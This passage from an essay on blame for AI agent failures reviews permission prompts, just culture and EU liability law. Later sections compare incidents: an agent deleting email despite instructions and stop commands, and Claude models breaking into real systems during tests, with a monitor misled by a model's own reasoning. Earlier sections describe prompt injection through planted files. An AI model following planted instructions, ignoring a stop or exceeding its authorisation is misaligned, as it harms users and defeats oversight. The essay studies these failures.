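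Cranor's framework also helps explain why the permission prompt is such a weak safeguard. She distinguishes warnings, which alert people to a hazard and ideally tell them how to avoid it, from notices, which give them facts and leave them to judge. The prompt interrupts the developer as a warning would, but like a notice, it gives only a fact, the text of a command. Cranor cautions that frequent interruptions about minor risks lead people to ignore similar-looking messages about serious ones.

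If missing information is the problem, adding it should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 actions by an AI agent. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know what is in the file.

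Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful actions. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence that put them together to state what the action would do, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the overall drop from the conventional prompt is large.

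The fullest display also slowed volunteers down. Their median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt. They found the work more demanding and turned down a few more harmless requests. Half of the actions in the experiment were harmful, and the volunteers had nothing to do except judge them. Even those with the conventional prompt took about ten times as long as the browser users who clicked through within 1.5 seconds. The better display would probably help less at work, where people have a bug to fix and a harmful command is one among thousands.

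The experiment supports the design view, since similar people made far fewer mistakes with a better screen. It also counts against relying on prompts at all, because even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the harmful actions. This is consistent with Cranor's advice to look first for a way to take the person out of the task, through automation or a sensible default, and to improve the message only if that fails. If people still make too many mistakes, designers should reconsider automation they had rejected as imperfect, because it may still do better than people.

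The framework cannot settle who is to blame. Cranor calls it a checklist rather than a precise model of how people think. Almost any mistake will fit somewhere in it, including one by someone who did not bother to be careful, so finding a weak stage does not prove that the designer was at fault. Whether the designer was at fault depends on whether they could have fixed the weakness at a reasonable cost.

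### When the users are programmers

In 2016, two groups of researchers argued that programmers need the same help as everyone else, even though they are supposed to know more about computers than the people who installed Android apps or struggled with PGP. Matthew Green and Matthew Smith's *Developers Are Not the Enemy!* covers cryptographic libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to add encryption to their software. Programmers often use these libraries wrongly and leave their customers' data exposed. Green and Smith blamed much of this on libraries that demand expert knowledge, and called for ones with safe defaults that are hard to misuse.

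Java's standard library has a well-known insecure default. If a programmer asks for AES, a respected encryption method, and specifies nothing else, the library encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which can reveal patterns in the original. The program runs and the data looks scrambled, so the programmer has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

In *You Are Not Your Developer, Either*, Yasemin Acar, Sascha Fahl and Michelle Mazurek argued that most developers are not security specialists and that security is a secondary goal for them, as it is for end users. Researchers should therefore study how developers use their tools instead of assuming that developers know best. The title plays on an old warning to designers that they are not their users.

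Akhawe and Felt's browser data give some support to the idea that technically skilled users are not always cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. However, the researchers were only guessing at skill from people's choice of software, and some of the Linux users may have had good reasons to look at a suspicious page.

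The argument is harder to apply to programmers, because they are designers as well as users. If a customer's mistake is the fault of the programmer who built the product, and the programmer's mistake is the fault of whoever built the library, blame can keep moving back until nobody in particular is responsible. Blame should sensibly stop with the party who could most easily have prevented the harm (the "cheapest cost avoider"). That is usually whoever set the default if the default was dangerous, but it is the programmer if they read, understood and dismissed a warning.

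### Objections to the design view

Some decisions have to stay with users, because only they know what they want. Whitten and Tygar accepted in 1999 that software can secure a connection automatically but cannot determine which files someone wants to share. Wang and colleagues make the same point about AI agents. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what matters, including limits the user never thought to mention, and no model can supply the missing information.

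Defenders of the design view can agree and still object to the prompts agents show. Cranor's test is whether the user knows something that would lead to a better decision than a default or an automatic rule. Someone who said "summary totals only" can tell that the raw invoices should not go to the auditor, provided the screen shows that they are in the file. A developer who sees a command to run a setup script often knows no more than the vendor about what the script will do. On this reasoning, vendors should ask users about purposes and recipients, and stop asking them to guess the effects of code.

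Another objection is that safe defaults make tools less useful. Wang and colleagues compare Aider, which has no sandbox, with Codex, which runs in an isolated container without network access. Codex is safer but less convenient. A container like that would have kept the credentials from leaving the developer's machine, but it would also have broken any legitimate setup script that needed to download a package. Users who run into such obstacles tend to click "always allow", which gives the agent more permissions that are rarely revoked.

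This is a good argument against blanket restrictions, but some protections barely inconvenience users. Akhawe and Felt describe how two browsers handled an otherwise respectable web page that tried to load a script from a site known to be dangerous. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, and the user had to decide whether to go on. Firefox blocked the script and showed the rest of the page, so its users got most of what they came for without having to make a decision. Keeping credentials away from an agent that is fixing an unrelated bug is a similar protection.

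Researchers on the design side also count lost usefulness as a security problem. Adams and Sasse found that people work around rules that obstruct their jobs, and then take the remaining rules less seriously. If a vendor's default is so strict that most customers switch it off, it does not keep those customers safe, even if the vendor can cite it in its own defence after an accident.

The objection that the design view excuses real negligence is stronger. Adams and Sasse themselves interviewed a man who used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that, if anything went wrong, "they get it in the neck, not you". He understood the system and was exploiting it. The fault was his, even if a better password policy might have made this harder.

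Design researchers mostly explain why large numbers of people fail, which doesn't excuse every individual. The failure rate helps show which cases the explanation covers. People heeded more than nine in ten of Firefox's malware warnings, so someone who clicked through one and infected an office network would struggle to blame the warning. People clicked through Chrome's old certificate warning seven times in ten, so someone who did the same was behaving typically. A high failure rate doesn't by itself prove the design is at fault, since a majority can be careless, but it is strong evidence against the design when people are trying to be careful. The 55.0% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that the design of agents' permission prompts is at fault.

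People can also be at fault for a loss without having to bear all of it. Herley cites a US banking rule that limits what customers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if they report the loss within two days. The limit applies even to a customer who negligently wrote the PIN on the card. The bank pays the rest, and it has the means to detect fraud across millions of accounts.

The employees Adams and Sasse studied were struggling with rules their employers had made, so "design" in this argument includes workplace rules as well as software. In the running example, the employer had forbidden running agents on machines with live credentials. If the employer had also provided a machine without live credentials, the team lead who ignored the rule has little excuse. If the only machine that could run the project's tests held the credentials, nobody could both follow the rule and do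 the work, and much of the fault lies with the employer.

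## The view that responsibility is shared among vendors, employers and users

People who hold a third view think that vendors, employers and users share responsibility, and that it is a mistake to look for a single culprit. Serious accidents usually need several failures at once, and punishing one person leaves the other failures in place. If the employer in the running example dismisses the developer, the next developer will inherit the same machine, with the same agent, live credentials and stream of prompts.

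### Active failures and latent conditions

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) describes two ways of explaining an accident. Someone who takes the person approach traces it to carelessness or poor motivation, and responds with discipline, retraining and warning posters. Someone who takes the system approach expects people to make mistakes and asks why the defences against those mistakes failed.

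James Reason compares defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move. A hazard that gets through one slice is normally stopped by the next, so an accident happens only when the holes line up.

If the agent's training, the permission prompt and a network filter each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But the failures are often connected. A tight deadline might lead the developer to approve prompts unread and the team lead to switch off a filter that keeps blocking downloads. Reason was also writing about accidents, in which the holes line up by chance, whereas an attacker looks for a way through and can try the same trick on thousands of developers.

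Reason distinguishes two kinds of failure. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. Some, such as time pressure and fatigue, provoke errors. Others leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that people don't trust or rules they can't follow.

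In the running example, the developer's click was the active failure. The deadline and the dozens of earlier prompts made a careless click likely, and the vendor's default and the live credentials on the machine made it harmful. The team lead had broken a rule, but by the time of the attack that decision was also a latent condition, one the developer may not have known about.

Not every latent condition is somebody's fault. Reason says the decisions behind them need not be mistaken, since almost any choice about design or staffing creates some weakness. A vendor has a good reason to let its agent read the whole project, because the agent needs those files to fix bugs. Letting it read the user's stored passwords as well is harder to defend.

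Reason supports his view with examples more than with tests. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, a figure that may not hold for software. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the model an investigator starts from influences what the investigator finds. Every company has deadlines and default settings, so an investigator who wants to blame them always can. A latent condition matters to the case only if changing it would have prevented the harm or made it less likely.

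### Just culture

Reason says that the operators at Chernobyl were wrong to break procedures and switch off safety systems. But he thinks an organisation can find its weaknesses only if people report their mistakes, which they won't do unless they trust it to treat them fairly. He therefore recommends a "just culture", in which everyone shares an understanding of which actions deserve blame.

Hospitals have worked out this idea in most detail. In an interview published by AHRQ, a US government health research agency, the engineer and lawyer David Marx gives the example of a driver who speeds without noticing as an honest error. He contrasts this with at-risk behaviour, a shortcut that increases the danger, such as doing a task from memory. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* describes recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial risk. The outcome should not decide the category.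 Two developers who approve the same malicious command have behaved in the same way, even if a network filter happens to stop one of the leaks.

After an honest error, the employer should console the person and change the system. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* recommends barriers and automation that make the error harder to commit, and rejects discipline as unfair and ineffective because the person intended neither the action nor the result. Under this approach, if a developer meant to click "deny" but hit the wrong button, the employer would add a confirmation step or move the agent into a sandbox.

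At-risk behaviour involves a choice, usually by someone who does not see the risk or thinks it is justified. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Barbara Olson on using a system of workplace justice to support safety* recommends coaching the person and reviewing the workflow. Approving prompts unread is at-risk behaviour because the developer chose not to read them. But coaching would be pointless if it only meant telling the developer to read everything. The employer could instead explain which commands to stop and check, such as scripts from outside the project, and reduce the number of other prompts.

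Recklessness warrants discipline, as when a developer knows that a project contains a planted file but still turns off every permission check and runs the agent on a machine with live credentials.

An employer that punishes honest errors may also discourage developers from reporting them. A developer who notices something odd an hour after approving a command can ask the security team to cancel the stolen credentials before anyone uses them, but may keep quiet if they expect to be fired.

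### The substitution test

Investigators often judge whether an individual is at fault by imagining someone else in the same position. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which English hospitals use when a safety review raises concerns about a member of staff, begins with this substitution test. The hospital considers whether colleagues with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If so, it keeps looking for causes in the system, and pursues the individual only if it still suspects recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

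If the answer is no or unclear, the hospital checks whether the person received the same training as their colleagues and had proper supervision. It then checks whether there was an agreed procedure and whether people could follow it in practice. It considers measures against the individual, from extra training to disciplinary action, only after further questions about intent, health and mitigating circumstances.

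The developer would probably pass the substitution test, because volunteers who saw a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues failed to stop most harmful actions. An employer could also run its own test by showing a harmless imitation of the command to comparable developers during ordinary work, without telling them what had happened.

The team lead has a lot to explain if the other team leads all kept agents off machines with live credentials. But if they all broke that rule too, the employer should examine the rule first.

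The test's obvious weakness is that a bad habit passes once everyone has it. The test can show that punishing one developer would be unfair, but not that approving commands unread is acceptable. The employer still has to deal with the habit across the whole team.

Someone also has to apply the test. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* raises this problem with an EU directive on reporting aviation incidents, which protects people who file reports from prosecution except for gross negligence. The state's own prosecutors and judges decide what counts as gross negligence. An employer judging a developer's mistake is in an even more awkward position, because it may find that its own deadlines or equipment were the main cause.

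### Dividing duties as cloud companies do

A just culture covers how an employer should treat its staff, but not what it can expect from its vendors. Cloud computing companies divide security duties with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. As Dave Vellante and Krista Case explain in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts there. Early customers often assumed that a provider such as Amazon would look after their data as well. The provider is responsible for a break-in at a data centre, but the customer is responsible if it leaves private files open to the public.

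The cloud division of responsibility works because the boundary is fairly clear and each party controls its own side. An agent works across the boundary. In the running example, the planted file was on the customer's machine, so under that division the customer should have kept it out. But the file was harmless until the vendor's agent followed the instructions in it, using the customer's permissions. The vendor and the customer can therefore each truthfully say that the failure began on the other's side.

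Vellante and Case argue that businesses using agents need to settle what each party may do, who can stop an agent, who can show afterwards what it did, and who bears the cost. In the running example, almost every question has a different answer. The agent could run anything the developer could, and the developer could stop it. The vendor was best placed to record which file had led to the command, and the employer had to deal with the leak. A contract that covers only who secures which part of the system leaves most of these questions unsettled.

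### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

EU law divides some of these duties between the provider of an AI system, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias.

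The article does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

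Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover an ordinary coding agent, because fixing bugs is not in itself a high-risk use. It much more clearly covers an assistant that screens job applications, like the one that followed an instruction hidden in a CV. Employers already have a weaker duty, whatever the level of risk, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before July 2026, they had to ensure that understanding.

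Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should not give providers alone the duty to deal with automation bias. The bias depends partly on the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the two articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes of automation bias they control.

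Enforcing this would be difficult. A single bad approval does not prove automation bias, because a careful person can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of people's decisions. A record of 60 approvals at two seconds each would be fairly persuasive, though the employer's workload might be as much to blame as the vendor's screen. They also worry that providers will treat a warning about automation bias as fulfilling their duty, which they consider insufficient because the article requires oversight to be effective.

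### Claims for a defective product

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, while the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. A substantially updated product counts as new, so an agent that vendors keep rebuilding could soon come under the new rules.

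The directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a link that the person has shown to be likely.

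A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor would therefore struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a hasty click on "approve", or that a warning to check every command made its product safe.

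Under the directive, an attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. The injured person's fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out, for example if they negligently failed to install a security update. A court could apply the same rule to someone who ignored an obvious sign of danger. Manufacturers cannot limit their liability to an injured person by contract, so a cap like the one in Anysphere's terms would not limit a claim.

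None of this is likely to help the employer in the running example. Under the directive, only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also does not cover data leaks or purely financial losses, although a victim may have a claim under data-protection law or a contract.

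Consumers do better under the directive, but not in every case. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, they could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup restores them. They would probably need another legal basis to claim for savings the agent sent to a thief, because that loss is purely financial. The directive therefore helps most with deleted personal files and least with stolen money and credentials, which attackers have more reason to want.

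US courts usually apply comparative negligence, which reduces a claimant's compensation by their share of the fault. A claimant whom a jury finds 40% at fault for a $200,000 loss recovers $120,000. In California and New York, even a claimant who was 90% at fault can recover the other 10%, but many states award nothing to someone who bears more than half of the fault. A few, including Virginia and Maryland, generally refuse compensation to anyone whose negligence contributed to the harm. Some states let juries assign part of the fault to an absent criminal, and the victim may never collect that part. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer has to cover it. American vendors also have more freedom to limit their liability by contract, especially towards businesses.

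### Whether anyone is left responsible

The main objection to sharing responsibility is that everyone can then blame someone else. The vendor cites its terms, the employer cites its rule, the team lead cites the deadline and the developer cites the number of prompts, all with some justification. They may also take less care beforehand, because each expects the others to catch the problem. When nobody accepts the blame, it tends to fall on the person nearest the accident, an effect the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

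Joint and several liability is a partial legal answer. It lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one liable party, and the liable parties then argue among themselves about their shares. The EU directive applies this rule to the businesses that make and supply a defective product. The rule protects victims from being sent from one company to the next, but it is not a guide for a team lead's day-to-day decisions.

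A better reply is to assign duties before anything goes wrong, giving each one to whoever can most easily prevent the failure it covers. Reason distinguishes active failures, whose exact form is often hard to foresee, from latent conditions, which people can find and fix in advance. In the running example, anyone who inspected the machine could have seen the live credentials, even though nobody could have predicted which command the developer would wrongly approve. The duties in that example might look like this.

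| Failure to prevent | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read credentials it does not need | Vendor | Block access by default |
| The prompt does not show where a command came from | Vendor | Trace the source and display it |
| The agent runs on a machine with live credentials | Employer | Supply a separate machine and check that teams use it |
| A team works around a security rule | Team lead | Follow the rule or report that it is unworkable |
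| An action plainly does not fit the task | User | Refuse it and report it |

The vendor's responsibility comes first because, by a rough estimate, prevention costs it much less per user. A developer who spends five minutes reading each of 50 commands a day, 250 days a year, would need about 1,040 hours, or more than half a working year, which costs $62,500 at $60 an hour. If a vendor with 100,000 users spent $1 million on keeping agents away from credentials, the cost would be $10 per user. The vendor's figures are invented, but its cost per user could be a thousand times higher and still be lower than the developer's. Keeping agents away from credentials by default would also stop this particular theft, but careful reading might not.

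The duty falls first on the user for other failures, such as a request to email the customer list during a bug fix, because the user knows what the job was. Assigning duties failure by failure also avoids choosing one "cheapest cost avoider" (the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost) for the whole accident. The vendor's failure to block access does not excuse a team lead who ignored a workable rule.

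One difficulty with dividing duties this way is that the vendor can hand its customers duties it could perform more cheaply itself, because it writes the contract and usually knows most about what a safer design would cost. Cursor's use of the phrase "shared responsibility" after the Mindgard report shows how easily this can happen. Regulators or large customers may have to insist on a different division, because an individual subscriber cannot.

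No list will cover every new attack. When a failure is one that nobody foresaw, the vendor is usually best placed to act first, since it can learn from attacks on all its customers and change the product for everyone. An employer that has turned off the vendor's protections would have a much weaker claim to that help.

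## Whom people blame after an automated assistant fails

The people who judge an accident are often jurors, managers and journalists who have never read any contract that divided the duties in advance. Their instincts about blame affect verdicts, dismissals and the pressure on companies to change their products. Psychologists study these instincts by describing an accident that a person and a machine both helped cause, and asking people whom they blame.

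### When a driver and a car both err

The best-known experiments are about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

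When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 Americans, making a mistake added about 64 points to a driver's blame rating, while being human made almost no difference. When both erred, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's. The gap seems to come from leniency towards machines that have a human partner. Machines that had done the same thing averaged 68 when their monitor was another machine and 57 when it was a human.

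The running example resembles the crashes in which both drivers erred, because the agent proposes a harmful command and the developer, who is supposed to monitor the agent, fails to stop it. Participants placed similar blame on the car and the company that designed it. If the findings carry over, a vendor that adds an approval step will attract less blame, even if the step makes the agent no safer.

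People blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the difference is much less certain. In a study that presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article, the difference in blame was about 11 points. When Awad and colleagues repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it shrank to 2.6 points out of 100. They warn that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary, but such a small difference is weak support for that conclusion.

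### Users, AI systems and developers

Newer experiments with AI assistants seem at first to contradict this. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had only asked it to make money and the system chose to hack, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

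The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who asks an AI to make money has done nothing obviously wrong, like the driver who was steering safely. When both parties do wrong, people blame the human more. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. The person who obeyed scored 87, the same as the person who gave the order in the original version, and the AI scored 57. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly reports that when a human and an AI share moral responsibility as teammates, people shift it onto the human.

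A compromised assistant could fall on either side of this line. The developer in the running example asked for a bug fix, an innocent goal, and the agent came up with the harmful command. That should direct blame at the agent. But the developer also approved the command, which looks wrong. This is only a guess about how people would react, because neither the car crashes nor the bank story involved a permission prompt or an outside attacker.

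Blame also depends on how someone describes the failure. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants saw the user as less of a cause but did not change their view of the AI much. In another version, they described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done nothing different. An incident report that mentions only "the agent" and "the user" could make the user look worse than one that also covers the vendor's decisions.

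People who oversee an AI system may not blame its designers either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. A decision aid that restricted which actions they could take did not change how responsible they thought the AI and its developer were.

Some people blame the AI itself, which raises the question of who bears that share of the blame when a court cannot assign it to an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two cases, dividing the fault in each among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. In at least one case, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. In the case where an AI system deleted a business's data, one of these jurors gave it 65% of the fault for not checking with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

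The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In one case, three jurors had each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers were quite different.

| Juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

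The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second spread it among the others roughly in proportion to the fault they already had. The third gave the victim and the user more than a proportional split would have, and gave the company less fault than it had before.

Blame ended up in the wrong place in 73% of the 97 judgments that had faulted the AI if the company should answer for everything its system does, and in 27% if blame should be spread proportionally. The jurors all had university degrees and never discussed the cases with one another, so a real jury might behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that blame first placed on the AI can shift to the user.

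### The moral crumple zone

Real accidents show a similar pattern, the moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who had little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The reactor then shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. A backup supply did not work because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing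 in the control room showed that valve's position.

The operators' instruments were misleading. No gauge showed the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

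Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. An Associated Press report on the regulator's findings opened by saying that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. A presidential commission recommended paying more attention to how people and control systems interact, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

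Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means an error by the person at the controls and leaves out the people who designed the controls or postponed the repairs. Calling the developer's approval of the setup script "human error" would likewise leave out whoever designed the prompt.

Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. In a counterexample she gives, a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on it. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain. Blame therefore seems more likely to fall on the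 nearest person when the news breaks quickly and that person appears to have had a chance to step in. A permission prompt makes any user appear to have had that chance.

### Hindsight, outcomes and the approval log

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. People who did not know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. The bias persisted in a further experiment, when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

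Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the person who made it could not have known what the outcome would be. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students thought better of the decision when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died. Yet students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such judgments.

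A log entry reading "user approved" makes both biases worse. Someone investigating the leak in the running example already knows which of the day's 200 approvals caused it, so they go straight to that line, where the command now looks suspicious and the click looks careless. They have no reason to look at the other 199 approvals, which may have been just as hasty but did no harm. The entry doesn't show whether the developer understood what they were approving, and the log may leave out what the prompt displayed and how long the developer had been answering prompts.

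After an assistant fails, investigators will often find a log entry showing that the user approved the action. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes attempted actions they had not requested. In the group that could set its own rules in advance, 148 of these actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them. A log would show the user's approval for those 133, even though the agent had started them unprompted.

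An employer that uses a substitution test can reduce both biases by hiding the outcome from the participating colleagues and showing them the full day's prompts instead of the one command. If few of them pick out the malicious command, the log is poor evidence of carelessness.

### Four incidents compared

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Elish recounts that the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

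In July 2025, an attacker planted instructions in the coding assistant Amazon Q that were meant to make it delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version as an official release. In its security bulletin, the company traced the problem to its own build configuration and said an error in the planted code had stopped that code from running. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

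In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an open-source agent to check with her before acting on her email. Yan recounts that the agent began deleting messages anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Yue wrote on X that she had made a beginner's mistake by trusting the agent after it had worked well on a small test inbox.

The fourth case concerns tests of Anthropic's Claude models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The company later found a fourth incident. The "users" here were Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment.

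| Incident | What the user did | What the design allowed | Who blamed whom | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | Failed to brake in time | The car drove with its built-in automatic braking off | Police and prosecutors blamed the driver, while investigators also faulted the software | Uber put two staff in each test car and kept automatic braking on |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Installed or updated an official product | An outsider's changes reached a release | Amazon blamed the attacker and its own configuration, and the attacker blamed Amazon | Amazon replaced the credentials involved and released a clean version |
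| Deleted email, 2026 | Told the agent to ask first | The agent could delete mail without permission | The user blamed herself | The agent saved the instruction as a permanent rule |
| Claude tests, 2026 | Told the models they had no internet access, without making sure of it | The models could reach real systems | Anthropic blamed the test set-up, and later the models as well | Anthropic tightened its monitoring and its requirements for test partners |

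Nobody seriously blamed Amazon's customers, who were not asked to approve anything and got no warning. The Uber driver and Yue each had a chance to step in. The driver was blamed by others, and Yue blamed herself. This fits what Elish found. But these four incidents became famous because people argued about them, so they cannot show how often users are blamed, especially since companies rarely announce that they have disciplined an employee for approving a bad command.

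Uber changed the car as well as the staffing, even though the criminal case was against the driver. The weakest repair was in the email case, where the agent had already ignored one instruction to ask first and might ignore the second too. As Yan points out, telling an agent what to do is not the same as having a system that enforces it.

### Blaming the model

Anthropic changed its mind about how much to blame its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In the tests, Claude was asked to break into fictional targets and told that it had no internet access, when it did. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. It promised to approach the fixes as if it were responsible, following the practice of blameless reviews. At the end of August, Anthropic's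 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

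In the most worrying case, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Investigators edited the evidence and reran the model from points partway through the incident. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The original instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, so part of the fault in that case lies with the people who wrote them.

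In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time under the same conditions. The model therefore made a large difference, but Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both the models and the set-up were causes, and isolating the tests would have been the more reliable fix.

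Anthropic now says its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they relied on what the models wrote. One of its newer monitoring systems, tested on the same transcript, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as true. Neither a model's written reasoning nor a log of user approvals reliably shows why something happened, so both need to be read cautiously. Anthropic is also judging its own products, although it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wide access to investigate.

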